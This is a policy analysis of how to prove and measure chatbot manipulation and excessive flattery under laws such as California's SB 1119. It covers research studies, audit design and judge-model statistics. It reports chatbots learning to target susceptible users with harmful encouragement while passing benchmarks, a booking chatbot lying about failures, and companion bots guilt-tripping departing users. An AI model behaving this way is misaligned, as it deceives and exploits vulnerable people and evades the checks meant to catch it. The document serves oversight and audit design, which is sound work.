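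Attachment may also discourage complaints, since users may be reluctant to report a chatbot they feel responsible for. Users of companion chatbots interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their chatbots often expressed needs, which made the users feel responsible for the chatbots' emotional well-being. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him.

### Chatbots that manipulate only some users

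An average score can hide manipulation aimed only at the people most likely to respond to it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in.

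Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Nobody programmed it to treat the two groups differently; it learned to do so because that earned the most approval.

If 2% of a chatbot's users are susceptible to manipulation, and it manipulates 90% of them and no one else, its average failure rate is 1.8%, so it would pass a test that tolerates 2%. A benchmark whose prompts include no susceptible users would give it a rate of zero. Similarly, Williams and colleagues found that when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks than it had before the training.

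Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. The researchers also used a judge model to remove bad conversations from the training data. This stopped a booking chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The users and their ratings were simulated, so these experiments can't show that any commercial chatbot targets susceptible people. But the necessary conditions are plausible. A company would have to train on user ratings, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update, and a few users would have to reward bad advice. An auditor could test for targeting by sending the same problems as a confident user and as one who says the chatbot is all he has, and reporting the two failure rates separately.

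### Whether manipulation changes what people do

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the farewell tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six replies, assigned at random, and participants could then leave or keep talking. The table shows what they did after four of the replies.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Extra time, on average |
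|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the differences are good evidence that the tactics caused people to stay. Enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Curiosity explained part of it for the hint about "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

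The new statutes poorly describe the most effective tactic, the hint. It expresses no distress, loneliness or guilt, so Washington's entry on simulated distress does not cover it. A prosecutor would probably have to argue that it discourages users from taking a break. Users may not object to it much. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges. Those who saw the begging or the grabbing were more inclined to quit the app and to think the company deserved to be sued, but those who saw the hint were not, although they rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye.

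These effects are small in practical terms. When the chatbot begged users to stay, they stayed only 26 seconds longer than after an ordinary goodbye. The experiment also can't show what happens when the same person hears the plea every night. They might learn to ignore it, or they might stop trying to leave.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. Some then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. Others read cards that favored one side. Afterward, participants could back their choice with money, for example by giving up part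 of their bonus.

The researchers gave versions of the model the same hidden goal but told only some of them to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the policy conversations, a judge model found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from the versions with this instruction and 8.8% of replies from those without it.

In the policy experiments, the versions that used manipulative tactics more than three times as often were not significantly more persuasive than the others, which suggests that these tactics do not reliably change minds. Both kinds of version generally persuaded more people than the cards did. In the finance experiments, the instruction to manipulate strengthened more people's existing views but made no significant difference to how many switched sides or invested their bonus.

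Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while maligning other people was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting. Still, an auditor can't assume that a chatbot with more manipulative replies changes more decisions.

Akbulut and colleagues compared a chatbot with a set of cards, so their measure of success includes people who changed their minds because the model gave them good reasons. This is a weakness for legal purposes, because to prove material distortion under EU law, an authority would want a comparison with an equally well-informed chatbot that argued honestly. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, and Indian participants usually responded differently from British and American ones. The researchers did not test companionship, which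 they list as a subject for future work.

### Loneliness and dependence over several weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialized less with other people. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for how lonely, dependent and sociable people had been at the start.

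This result would not prove a plaintiff's claim that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose marriage broke up in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, a limitation that *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to a type of conversation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion report, lists the effects of both among the team's preregistered questions. With time of use held constant, people assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than those who could talk about anything. A law against fostering dependence could therefore favor different designs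 than one against fostering loneliness.

A British trial comes closer to what a court would need, because it randomly assigned how the chatbot behaved. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes how 2,028 adults each talked to one of five versions of the same model on weekdays for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make each version more or less "relationship-seeking". The more relationship-seeking versions simulated emotion, talked about themselves and showed a personal interest in the user.

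People who talked to the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people who talked to the colder versions. People initially rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation.

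Of all participants, 23% became more attached to the chatbot while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that the warmer versions produced one more such case for every 23 people than the colder versions did. The moderately relationship-seeking version produced the strongest attachment, because the most effusive one put people off. A ban on extreme displays of emotion could therefore leave the version that produces the most attachment legal.

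A chatbot that causes no harm on average can still seriously harm a few people. If it gravely harmed one user in 1,000, a trial that gave it to 2,000 people would be expected to include only two cases.

Other studies of companion apps reach mixed conclusions, partly because they compare the apps with different alternatives. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment in which texting with a companion relieved loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned person. It also covers a study in which students who used a wellness companion for six weeks felt better than students without the app. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research in which companion users expressed more distress of several kinds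 but also described feeling supported.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of flattery or pleading. A court that accepted that a companion app had harmed someone would still have to decide whether the app's manipulative replies caused the harm, or whether the person would have withdrawn from friends even with an honest companion.

### Which evidence fits which legal element

The table matches each study design to the part of a legal case that it supports best.

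| Study design | Legal element | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke dark patterns (Kran and colleagues) | Technique | How often it occurs in ordinary use |
| Goodbyes sent to real apps (De Freitas and colleagues) | Technique, in a product on the market | Whether long-term users get the same replies |
| Randomly assigned replies to a goodbye (De Freitas and colleagues) | Causation, for a short delay in leaving | Whether the delays add up to anything serious |
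| Discussions before a choice (Akbulut and colleagues) | Distorted decision | How much of the change came from manipulation |
| Four weeks with a randomly assigned version (Kirk and colleagues) | Causation, for attachment | Significant harm, which did not appear on average |
| Comparison of heavy and light users (Fang and colleagues) | Possible harm | Whether the chatbot caused it |

None of these studies covers the whole causal chain that Article 5 requires. An authority could combine them, for instance by using an audit to prove the technique and an experiment to show that it delays people. The authority would still need other evidence, such as the widower's records and testimony, to prove that months of delays did him significant harm.

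### Vulnerable users and company logs

An experiment that directly showed significant harm would be very hard to justify, because researchers would have to expose bereaved or suicidal people to a pleading chatbot for months and wait for some of them to get worse. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes in their experiments low for this reason. Kirk and colleagues rightly monitored their participants' welfare throughout, but careful monitoring makes a trial less likely to reproduce what happens to someone alone at home. Testing children would be even harder to justify. Participants averaged 42 years old in the farewell experiment and 40 in the MIT trial, so neither study shows how minors respond.

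A safer experiment would remove the suspected cause. If a company's chatbot already pleads with users, the company could turn the pleading off for all users in random order over several months. Researchers could then compare users who no longer received the pleas with those who still did. No one would face a new risk, although a company with strong evidence of harm ought to turn the pleading off for everyone at once.

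Logs from deployed chatbots can also show rare problems that a trial would miss. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because the chatbot validated what the user already believed. About one in 2,100 contained signs that the user's view had actually become distorted, such as the user acting on a conspiracy theory the chatbot had confirmed.

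The second figure is probably too low, because people who act on bad advice may never return to tell the chatbot. The ratings are fairly rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a judge model could rate a conversation moderate when a person would rate it severe. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that used thumbs-up ratings to look for harm could therefore miss these conversations.

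Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately to protect users' privacy. With users' consent, researchers could instead follow the same people for months and see, for example, whether the widower gradually stops mentioning his brother. Comparing people who receive many pleas with people who receive few could be misleading, because users who are already attached to the chatbot may receive the most pleas. It would be fairer to compare the groups that companies create when they randomly assign users to one of two versions of a chatbot.

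Researchers can't tell from chat logs how well users sleep or whether they still visit their families, so surveys would also be needed. The users in the worst state may be the least likely to answer, so researchers would have to follow up with those who stopped responding before concluding that a chatbot was harmless.

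## Turning one legal clause into a pass-or-fail test

California's SB 1119 requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a companion chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child. The clause is specific enough to test, but testing is hard because the wording is vague and the clause prescribes no way to measure such praise. The test described here is an illustration, not an official method, and its operator and results are invented. The operator's chatbot helps teenagers with schoolwork and talks with them about their lives. Failing the test would be strong evidence of a violation but wouldn't prove one, since the operator might still have taken reasonable measures.

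### Unit, rubric and baseline

An auditor could count failures by message, by conversation or by child. Single messages are quick to label but often lack the context the clause mentions. "This is brilliant" is disproportionate after a mediocre essay but fair after a fourteen-year-old finds her own proof of a theorem. A child's whole history would show flattery that builds up over weeks, but it takes far longer to read and exposes much more of the child's private life. The auditor in this example counts by conversation, and a conversation fails if any message in it contains disproportionate praise.

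The rubric has to separate praise from other kind remarks. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues define praise in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) as a positive evaluation of a user's attributes, performance or products. "I understand why you feel that way" is validation and "Keep trying" is encouragement, so neither counts as praise. This definition suits California's wording, which covers praise and flattery but not agreement.

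Raters also need a scale for how strong a compliment is. Vennemeyer and colleagues built theirs by showing people four compliments at a time and asking which was strongest and which was weakest. After 718 comparisons, they placed the sentences on a seven-point scale, with "Yes, that's correct" at the bottom and a sentence calling the user's independent thinking "brave and wonderful" at the top. Comparing compliments tends to give more consistent results than scoring each one separately.

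The auditor would then write anchor examples for common situations. The table gives some for one in which a fifteen-year-old pastes in a mediocre history essay and asks what is wrong with it.

| Chatbot's reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Your opening is clear. The second half needs evidence." | Proportionate | The praise is mild and refers to something in the essay |
| "Good work, this is a solid essay," followed by two weaknesses | Proportionate | The praise is general, but the student gets the criticism she asked for |
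| "Great job, this is really strong," with no weaknesses | Depends on the baseline | Some teachers might say this |
| "This is brilliant. Don't change a word." | Excessive | The praise is far above the essay's quality and discourages revision |

To settle the third case, the auditor needs to know what informed adults would say to the same child. Schoneveld and Brummelman (2023), in *You did incredibly well!*, asked 106 primary school teachers, nearly all in the Netherlands, to write exactly what they would tell an 11-year-old who had earned one of the highest grades in the class. Praise appeared in 84% of the replies, and 18% of that praise was inflated, meaning it included a word such as "incredibly" or "amazing". A chatbot that never used such words would be more restrained than these teachers.

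The auditor could collect similar replies from 20 teachers for each of 150 scenarios that cover different ages, requests and qualities of work. A chatbot's praise is excessive if it is stronger than anything the 20 teachers wrote for that scenario. A chatbot that praised children just as the teachers do would still fail about 5% of the time, because it would be the most effusive of the 21 in about one scenario out of 21.

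A baseline taken from adults also includes their faults. In the Dutch study, 23% of teachers' praise was inflated when the child came from a poor family, compared with 14% for a rich family, although the grades were the same. The auditor's teachers should therefore see the child's age and work but not the family's circumstances. Praise that is normal among teachers can still be bad for a child. Schoneveld and Brummelman also asked 63 children aged 10 to 13 about two pupils with equal scores, one who got inflated praise and one who got modest praise. 79% of the children thought the pupil who got inflated praise was less smart.

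Vennemeyer and colleagues use a formula instead of a panel of adults. They score the quality of the user's contribution from 0 to 1, score the user's expected ability on the same scale, and subtract the second number from the first to get a gap. They fitted this curve to their own judgments of which replies were excessive:

warranted praise = 3.22 / (1 + e^(1.335 − 4.23 × gap))

One sentence of the strongest praise counts as 1 unit. Suppose a page of writing scores 0.5. If it comes from a nine-year-old whose expected score is 0.2, the formula allows about 1.6 units, so "This is brilliant" is acceptable. If it comes from a seventeen-year-old whose expected score is 0.7, the formula allows about 0.3 units, and the same sentence is excessive.

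The formula's assumptions can at least be inspected, and one is questionable. The formula leaves out effort, so a child who works hard but still falls short of expectations deserves almost no praise. Many teachers would disagree. The researchers warn against treating their numbers as universal standards.

### Whether independent raters agree

Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 replies as warranted or excessive and reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.74. They then recruited two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years of experience, and gave them a definition of praise but no training in the researchers' method. The teachers' kappa was 0.58 with each other and averaged only 0.45 with the researchers.

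Those numbers make agreement on violations sound higher than it is. Suppose each rater flags 17% of replies, the share that the researchers judged excessive for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The second rater would then confirm about 79% of the first rater's flags with a kappa of 0.74, about 65% with 0.58, and about 55% with 0.45. Two auditors with little more than the statute's words to go on might well disagree about a third or more of the violations either of them found.

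Training and anchor examples should improve agreement between raters. The Dutch researchers' coders reached 0.78 on inflated praise, probably because they mostly had to look for certain kinds of words. But raters who share a rubric agree partly because someone else has decided the hard cases. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) explains that a chatbot's agreement with a user's sum can be checked against the right answer, whereas praise has no objective ground truth. Whoever writes the anchor examples therefore decides much of what "disproportionate" means.

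In the example, three trained raters independently label each conversation in a sample, and the majority decides. The auditor reports how much the raters agreed before any discussion and keeps the unclear cases in the results.

### Test conversations that match real use

The choice of topics can matter more than the choice of chatbot. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 0.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies to chemistry questions and 41.9% of those to moral reasoning questions. A test with nine chemistry questions for every moral reasoning question would therefore give a rate of about 4.5%, and reversing the proportions would give about 38%.

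When the researchers added "What do you think?" to users' messages, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 7.1% to 15.2%. Students who paste in an essay often ask something similar, so a test without such requests would be too easy.

The auditor should take the mix of topics, ages, requests and conversation lengths from the operator's own logs. Long conversations need care because Vennemeyer and colleagues mostly tested short ones, and Pulipaka and colleagues found that nearly all failures came after the first reply. California's SB 1119 suggests a maximum length for the main test sessions, since its default settings limit a child to one hour of continuous use. The defaults also turn off memory between conversations. A parent can change these settings, so the auditor would include hour-long sessions under the defaults, then repeat part of the test with memory on and the time limit off.

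How many conversations are enough? If none of *n* independent conversations fails, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is the value of *p* that solves this equation:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 3,000 conversations the answer is about 0.1%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by *n*.

The auditor's 3,000 conversations are not fully independent, because they come from running each of the 150 scenarios 20 times with different wording and lengths. If a chatbot handles one version of a scenario well, it will probably handle the others well, so the later versions add less information. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where *m* is the number of versions per scenario and *r* measures how alike their results are. With *m* at 20 and *r* at 0.1, the 3,000 conversations provide only about as much information as 1,030 independent ones, and the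 upper bound rises to about 0.3%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to compare reviews of scientific papers, had a similar problem with comparisons that came from the same reviewed paper. It calculated its margins of error by resampling whole papers, and the auditor could do the same with whole scenarios.

### What a judge model's flags are worth

Reading 3,000 conversations, some of them an hour long, would take people months, so the auditor uses a judge model. A general instruction to look for flattery isn't accurate enough. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen excessive reply above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%, and GPT-5.4 with a general rubric scored 70%. The researchers' method, which has a model label each sentence and then compares the total praise with the amount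 warranted, scored 92% against their own labels and 84% against the two teachers' labels.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that a judge model's flattery ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, correlated with people's ratings at least as strongly as people's ratings correlated with each other. That is encouraging, but correlation alone isn't enough to set a pass mark. A judge that always scored two points higher than a person would correlate perfectly with that person but flag far more conversations at the same pass mark.

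For a pass-or-fail test, the auditor needs to know the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of excessive conversations it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable conversations it does not flag. Suppose sensitivity is 90%, specificity is 95%, and 2% of conversations are truly excessive.

| | Conversations | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive | 60 | 54 |
| Acceptable | 2,940 | 147 |
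| Total | 3,000 | 201 |

The judge flags 6.7% of the conversations, more than three times the true rate. Although the judge is fairly accurate, only about 27% of its flags are correct, because acceptable conversations are so much more common than unacceptable ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

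true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the calculation is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which recovers the true rate of 2%.

The correction is only as accurate as its inputs. The same flags would imply a true rate of 0.8% if the judge's specificity were 94%, and 3.1% if it were 96%. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 1,800 acceptable conversations.

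The auditor also can't measure the judge once and reuse the numbers for every chatbot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that the formula's denominator for one judge on biology questions was 0.38 when the judge graded one model and only 0.09 when it graded another. Using the same numbers for both models can make the worse one look better, with apparently high confidence. A regulator that ranked companion chatbots this way could penalize the wrong company.

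When violations are rare, it is better to use the judge as a filter and have people read everything it flags. In the example, the raters confirm 54 of the 201 flagged conversations. Dividing 54 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 60 violations, which is again 2% of 3,000. Because the raters remove the false alarms, the judge's specificity no longer affects the estimate. The raters still have to check the sensitivity on conversations already known to be excessive. If they use 200 of those, and the auditor allows for the repeated scenarios, the 95% interval is about 1.1% to 2.9%.

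### The limit, and how the verdict flips

The auditor in the example sets the limit at 5%, because a chatbot that praised children as the teachers do would fail about that often. The operator is well below the limit and passes. The table shows the effect of changing one or two choices. The 9% in the third row is invented, and the other figures follow from the example, assuming ten chatbot messages per conversation and one excessive message in each failed conversation.

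| Choice | Measured rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, with a 5% limit | 2% of conversations | Pass |
| Count children over a month of 30 conversations each | 45% of children | Fail |
| Call praise excessive if it is stronger than the typical teacher's | 9% of conversations | Fail |
| Lower the limit to 1% | 2% of conversations | Fail |
| Lower the limit to 1%, but count messages | 0.2% of messages | Pass |
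| Set the limit at 2% and make the operator prove it is below | 2%, give or take | Fail |
| Set the limit at 2% and make the state prove the operator is above | 2%, give or take | Pass |

The chatbot's replies are the same in every row. The 45% figure comes from 1 − 0.98^30, which assumes that excessive praise is spread randomly. The figure would be much lower if the chatbot flattered only a few devoted users.

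The last two rows differ only in who loses when the evidence is unclear. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts the burden of proof on the operator. Its method treats a model as over the limit unless the data show otherwise, and caps the chance of wrongly certifying it at a chosen level, such as 5%. The method relies on the judge's flags without having people read them all, so a model needs a lower flagged share to pass when fewer human labels are available to check the judge.

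That can make a test impossible to pass. For example, the limit might be 2%, with the judge described above scoring 3,000 independent conversations. If people have labeled 1,000 acceptable and 200 excessive conversations to calibrate the judge, the chatbot passes when the judge flags fewer than about 5.4% of the 3,000. If they have labeled only 100 acceptable and 20 excessive ones, the cutoff drops to about 3.1%. Even a flawless chatbot would then fail, because the judge would mistakenly flag about 5% of its conversations. An agency that puts the burden on operators must require enough human labels for a good product to pass.

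The research does not show that children are safe at 5% and harmed at 6%. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured praise, not its effects on users. The teachers' rate is a defensible starting point, but someone could reasonably argue for a stricter limit because a chatbot can talk to a child every evening, while a teacher's attention is divided among a whole class.

### How child-resistant packaging got its test

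Product safety regulators have turned comparably vague words into a test before. A 1970 US law requires the packaging of certain poisonous household products to be "significantly difficult" for children under five to open and "not difficult for normal adults to use properly". According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995), testers originally gave packages to 200 children aged 42 to 51 months. For a package to pass, at least 85% of the children had to fail to open it within five minutes, and at least 80% had to fail within ten, even after watching an adult open one. At least 90% of an adult panel had to succeed. The commission's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs* give the same three percentages today.

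The agency also controls details that might otherwise change the result. Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015), testers read from a script, which includes telling children halfway through that they may use their teeth. No more than 20% of the children in a group may come from one site. Testing starts with 50 children. A package passes if at most three open it within five minutes and at most five within ten. It fails if at least 11 open it within five minutes or at least 15 within ten. If the result falls in between, testers add another 50 children, up to a total of 200. A chatbot test could likewise save extra conversations for borderline products.

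The longest dispute was over the baseline, the age of the adult test panel, because a bottle that passed with younger adults could fail with older ones. The panel was originally aged 18 to 45. Even in that age group, between 22% and 64% of people, depending on the type of package, had difficulty using packages that had passed the test. Frustrated customers left the caps off or moved their pills to other containers, where children found them. The agency started to revise the test in 1983, proposed a panel aged 60 to 75 in 1990, and settled on ages 50 to 70 in 1995.

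The two panels are also a precedent for setting separate limits on flattery and coldness. Packaging has to pass with both children and adults, because a manufacturer could easily pass the child test alone with a bottle that nobody can open.

Companies complained about borderline cases too. If exactly 90% of adults can use a package, it will pass a test with a panel of 100 only about 58% of the time. The agency's staff proposed testing up to 400 adults to make the results more reliable, but companies objected to the burden and the agency kept the panel at 100. Any limit for chatbots will also produce some arbitrary results near the line, and reducing them costs money.

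The comparison fails when someone records the result, because a tester can see whether a bottle is open but has to judge whether praise is disproportionate. A chatbot test therefore needs rules for raters that the packaging test did not.

### Who should make the choices

Under California's SB 1119, operators make most of these choices for now. The law requires a risk assessment that cites the public benchmarks the operator consulted and describes any other tests it ran. An operator that used only public benchmarks must explain why. The harms the assessment covers include severe psychological injury but not excessive praise, so an operator could comply with this part of the law without measuring praise. An operator that did measure it could choose the unit, baseline and limit that suited its product.

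The legislature should choose the unit to count and decide who bears the burden of proof, because both are judgments about what the law is for. California's penalties apply "per affected child", which hints at its choice of unit. Counting children would make the law much stricter than counting conversations, and legislators should say whether they meant that.

An agency is better placed to set the baseline and the limit. It can hold hearings, commission the teachers' replies and revise the numbers when the evidence changes. It would have to move faster than the packaging regulators, who took 12 years to change one panel, because companies can update a chatbot several times a year.

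The technical parts, such as anchor examples, scripts, sample sizes and checks on the judge model, suit a standards body, which could update them without new legislation. That body would have few established measures to work from: *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the lack of standardized tools and metrics among the main obstacles to auditing AI systems. Chatbot companies would probably supply much of the expertise, and they have an interest in lenient anchor examples. The agency should therefore have teachers and other outsiders label a sample with the proposed rubric, and reject the rubric if it passes praise that most of them consider excessive.

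## How compliance audits work and where they fail

Under California's SB 1119, the operator is the first to check whether its chatbot harms children. An independent auditor checks later, if at all, and the attorney general normally receives only the operator's summary of the auditor's findings.

### The operator's own assessment

From July 1, 2027, SB 1119 requires an operator that admits children to complete a written risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The operator must summarize the results of "any evaluation" of each covered harm, such as severe psychological harm, and describe its methods in general terms. It must also cite benchmarks, justify any reliance on public ones alone, and describe any outside experts who helped it develop new tests. Finally, it must take reasonable measures against the risks it identified and document those measures.

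The duty to justify is weak because the law doesn't define a good justification. An operator could write that a well-known benchmark is the accepted measure of sycophancy, even though different benchmarks have ranked the same companies' models in opposite orders. The words "any evaluation" are also loose because, read literally, they let an operator that ran few evaluations write a short summary.

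The June 2026 draft would have made operators consider "empirical data from actual use", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law doesn't require this, so an operator whose logs are full of inflated praise could base its assessment on a benchmark that its chatbot passes. The enacted law is better on timing, since it requires an assessment before every substantial change, while the draft required one once a year.

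### The independent audit

Operators must have their existing companion chatbots audited by January 1, 2029, and every two years after that. A chatbot launched later needs an audit before release. Operators with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are exempt until 2032. A California Legislature analysis cites an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps in use worldwide, and most of their makers are probably below that threshold. The exemption may therefore cover several of the apps that De Freitas and colleagues found sending pleas to departing users.

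SB 1119 defines the audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that an operator needs to comply. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary documentation, but the operator can require the auditor to read it on the premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The law doesn't mention access to the model or to conversation logs. An auditor could argue that logs count as documentation, but an operator could disagree and refuse to hand them over.

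The table compares the June draft with the law that the governor signed.

| | June 2026 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | Every two years, and before some riskier updates |
| Method | Attorney general's regulations | The auditor's choice, following industry standards where suitable ones exist |
| What the attorney general receives | The full report | The operator's summary, and the full report only "for cause" |
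| What the public receives | The attorney general's annual report on audits | A high-level summary on the operator's website |
| What researchers receive | Anonymized and aggregated audit data | Nothing beyond the public summary |

Industry groups got much of what they wanted. A coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce had told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that audits were burdensome and ineffective, and that the legislature itself should define their role. TechNet, a technology trade association, objected to sending proprietary information to the state even in confidence. But Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that wanted the bill to protect adults too, had also recommended auditing every two years, so the longer interval wasn't only a concession to industry.

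The regulations were probably the greater loss. According to the California Legislature, they would have had to include procedures for assessing compliance, so the attorney general could have set the unit, baseline and limit for a clause such as the one on excessive praise. Under the enacted law, two auditors can choose different methods and reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot. CIO Dive reports that a related measure, SB 813, concerns outside organizations that verify AI systems' compliance with state law. Such organizations might eventually agree on shared methods.

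The legislature passed two versions of the audit section. One requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, but it applies only if AB 1405, a separate law on AI auditors, does not take effect by January 1, 2027. The state enacted AB 1405 on September 9, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so the other version should apply. It requires auditors to sign a statement that they followed AB 1405's rules, and auditors who break those rules can lose their state registration.

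Losing the perjury clause probably matters little for flattery. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an auditor who sincerely considers "Great job, this is really strong" proportionate doesn't commit perjury by saying so.

The operator must send the attorney general its summary within 30 business days of receiving the audit. One of its officers must attest that the summary is accurate, though this too is expressly not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause, and the operator can redact trade secrets and private information. The full report stays confidential, but the attorney general can use it to enforce the law. SB 1119 doesn't define "cause", and the operator writes the summary where the attorney general would naturally look for it. The attorney general's staff may do better to open a few accounts and talk to the chatbot themselves.

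The auditor describes any material deviation from the law and the explanation for it, but doesn't pass or fail the operator. Ignoring the report could be expensive, because the maximum penalty is three times as high for an intentional violation as for a negligent one. An operator that continues a practice after its own auditor has called it a violation would have trouble claiming it was only negligent. Families can sue only over harm from failures in the safeguards themselves, such as the crisis protocol and the measures against listed behaviors, not over a missing audit or risk assessment.

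### Passing on process and failing on outputs

A process audit checks whether the operator had suitable policies and followed them, while an output audit examines what the chatbot told children. SB 1119 mainly requires a process audit. The report must include documentation of the operator's tests of its safeguards, but the auditor doesn't have to run any tests.

A process audit can pass an operator whose chatbot flatters everyone. Suppose an operator has a written rule against excessive praise and a vice president in charge of it. Before each release, staff run a public benchmark that compares the chatbot's praise for the user's essay with its praise for a classmate's. The chatbot calls every essay brilliant, so the benchmark finds no difference and the chatbot passes. The vice president then signs the release form. A process auditor finds the rule, the test result and the signature, and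 passes the operator.

An output auditor then opens accounts as fifteen-year-olds and submits 300 mediocre essays. The chatbot overpraises 90 of them, a 30% failure rate. That result doesn't settle the case, because the operator must take reasonable measures, not guarantee perfect outputs. But it does raise doubt about whether a reasonable operator would have relied on that benchmark, a question the process auditor might never have asked.

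A good process auditor would check whether each of a company's rules has a test that enforces it. Before the GPT-4o update, this check would have shown that OpenAI had no test for the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy. An auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the release procedure might have passed the company. Two auditors should usually agree on whether a test exists, because they don't have to judge how much praise an essay deserves.

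OpenAI has now agreed to something similar. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on November 13, 2026, describes a plan for the research organization's staff to work at OpenAI for six weeks. They will examine how well the company's internal evaluations capture behaviors such as deception and manipulation, and give their findings to the company and the public. That is closer access than SB 1119 guarantees, but the arrangement is voluntary and covers the company's tests rather than what the chatbot has been telling teenagers.

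### Updates after the audit

At the pace of GPT-4o's five major updates in its first year, an operator would release ten updates between one audit and the next.

SB 1119 partly addresses this problem by requiring a new audit before an operator releases a substantial modification, but only if the operator's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The April 2025 update would probably not have met that condition, because an honest assessment based on OpenAI's evaluations at the time could have shown no increase.

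Small changes can also add up. Suppose the chatbot overpraises children in 2% of conversations at the time of the audit, and each of ten updates adds half a percentage point. No single update looks material, but the rate reaches 7%, above the 5% limit in the earlier example. A legislature could prevent this by requiring operators to rerun a fixed test after every update and compare the result with that of the last audited version, not just the previous version. A large enough rise would trigger a new audit, whatever the operator thought of the risk.

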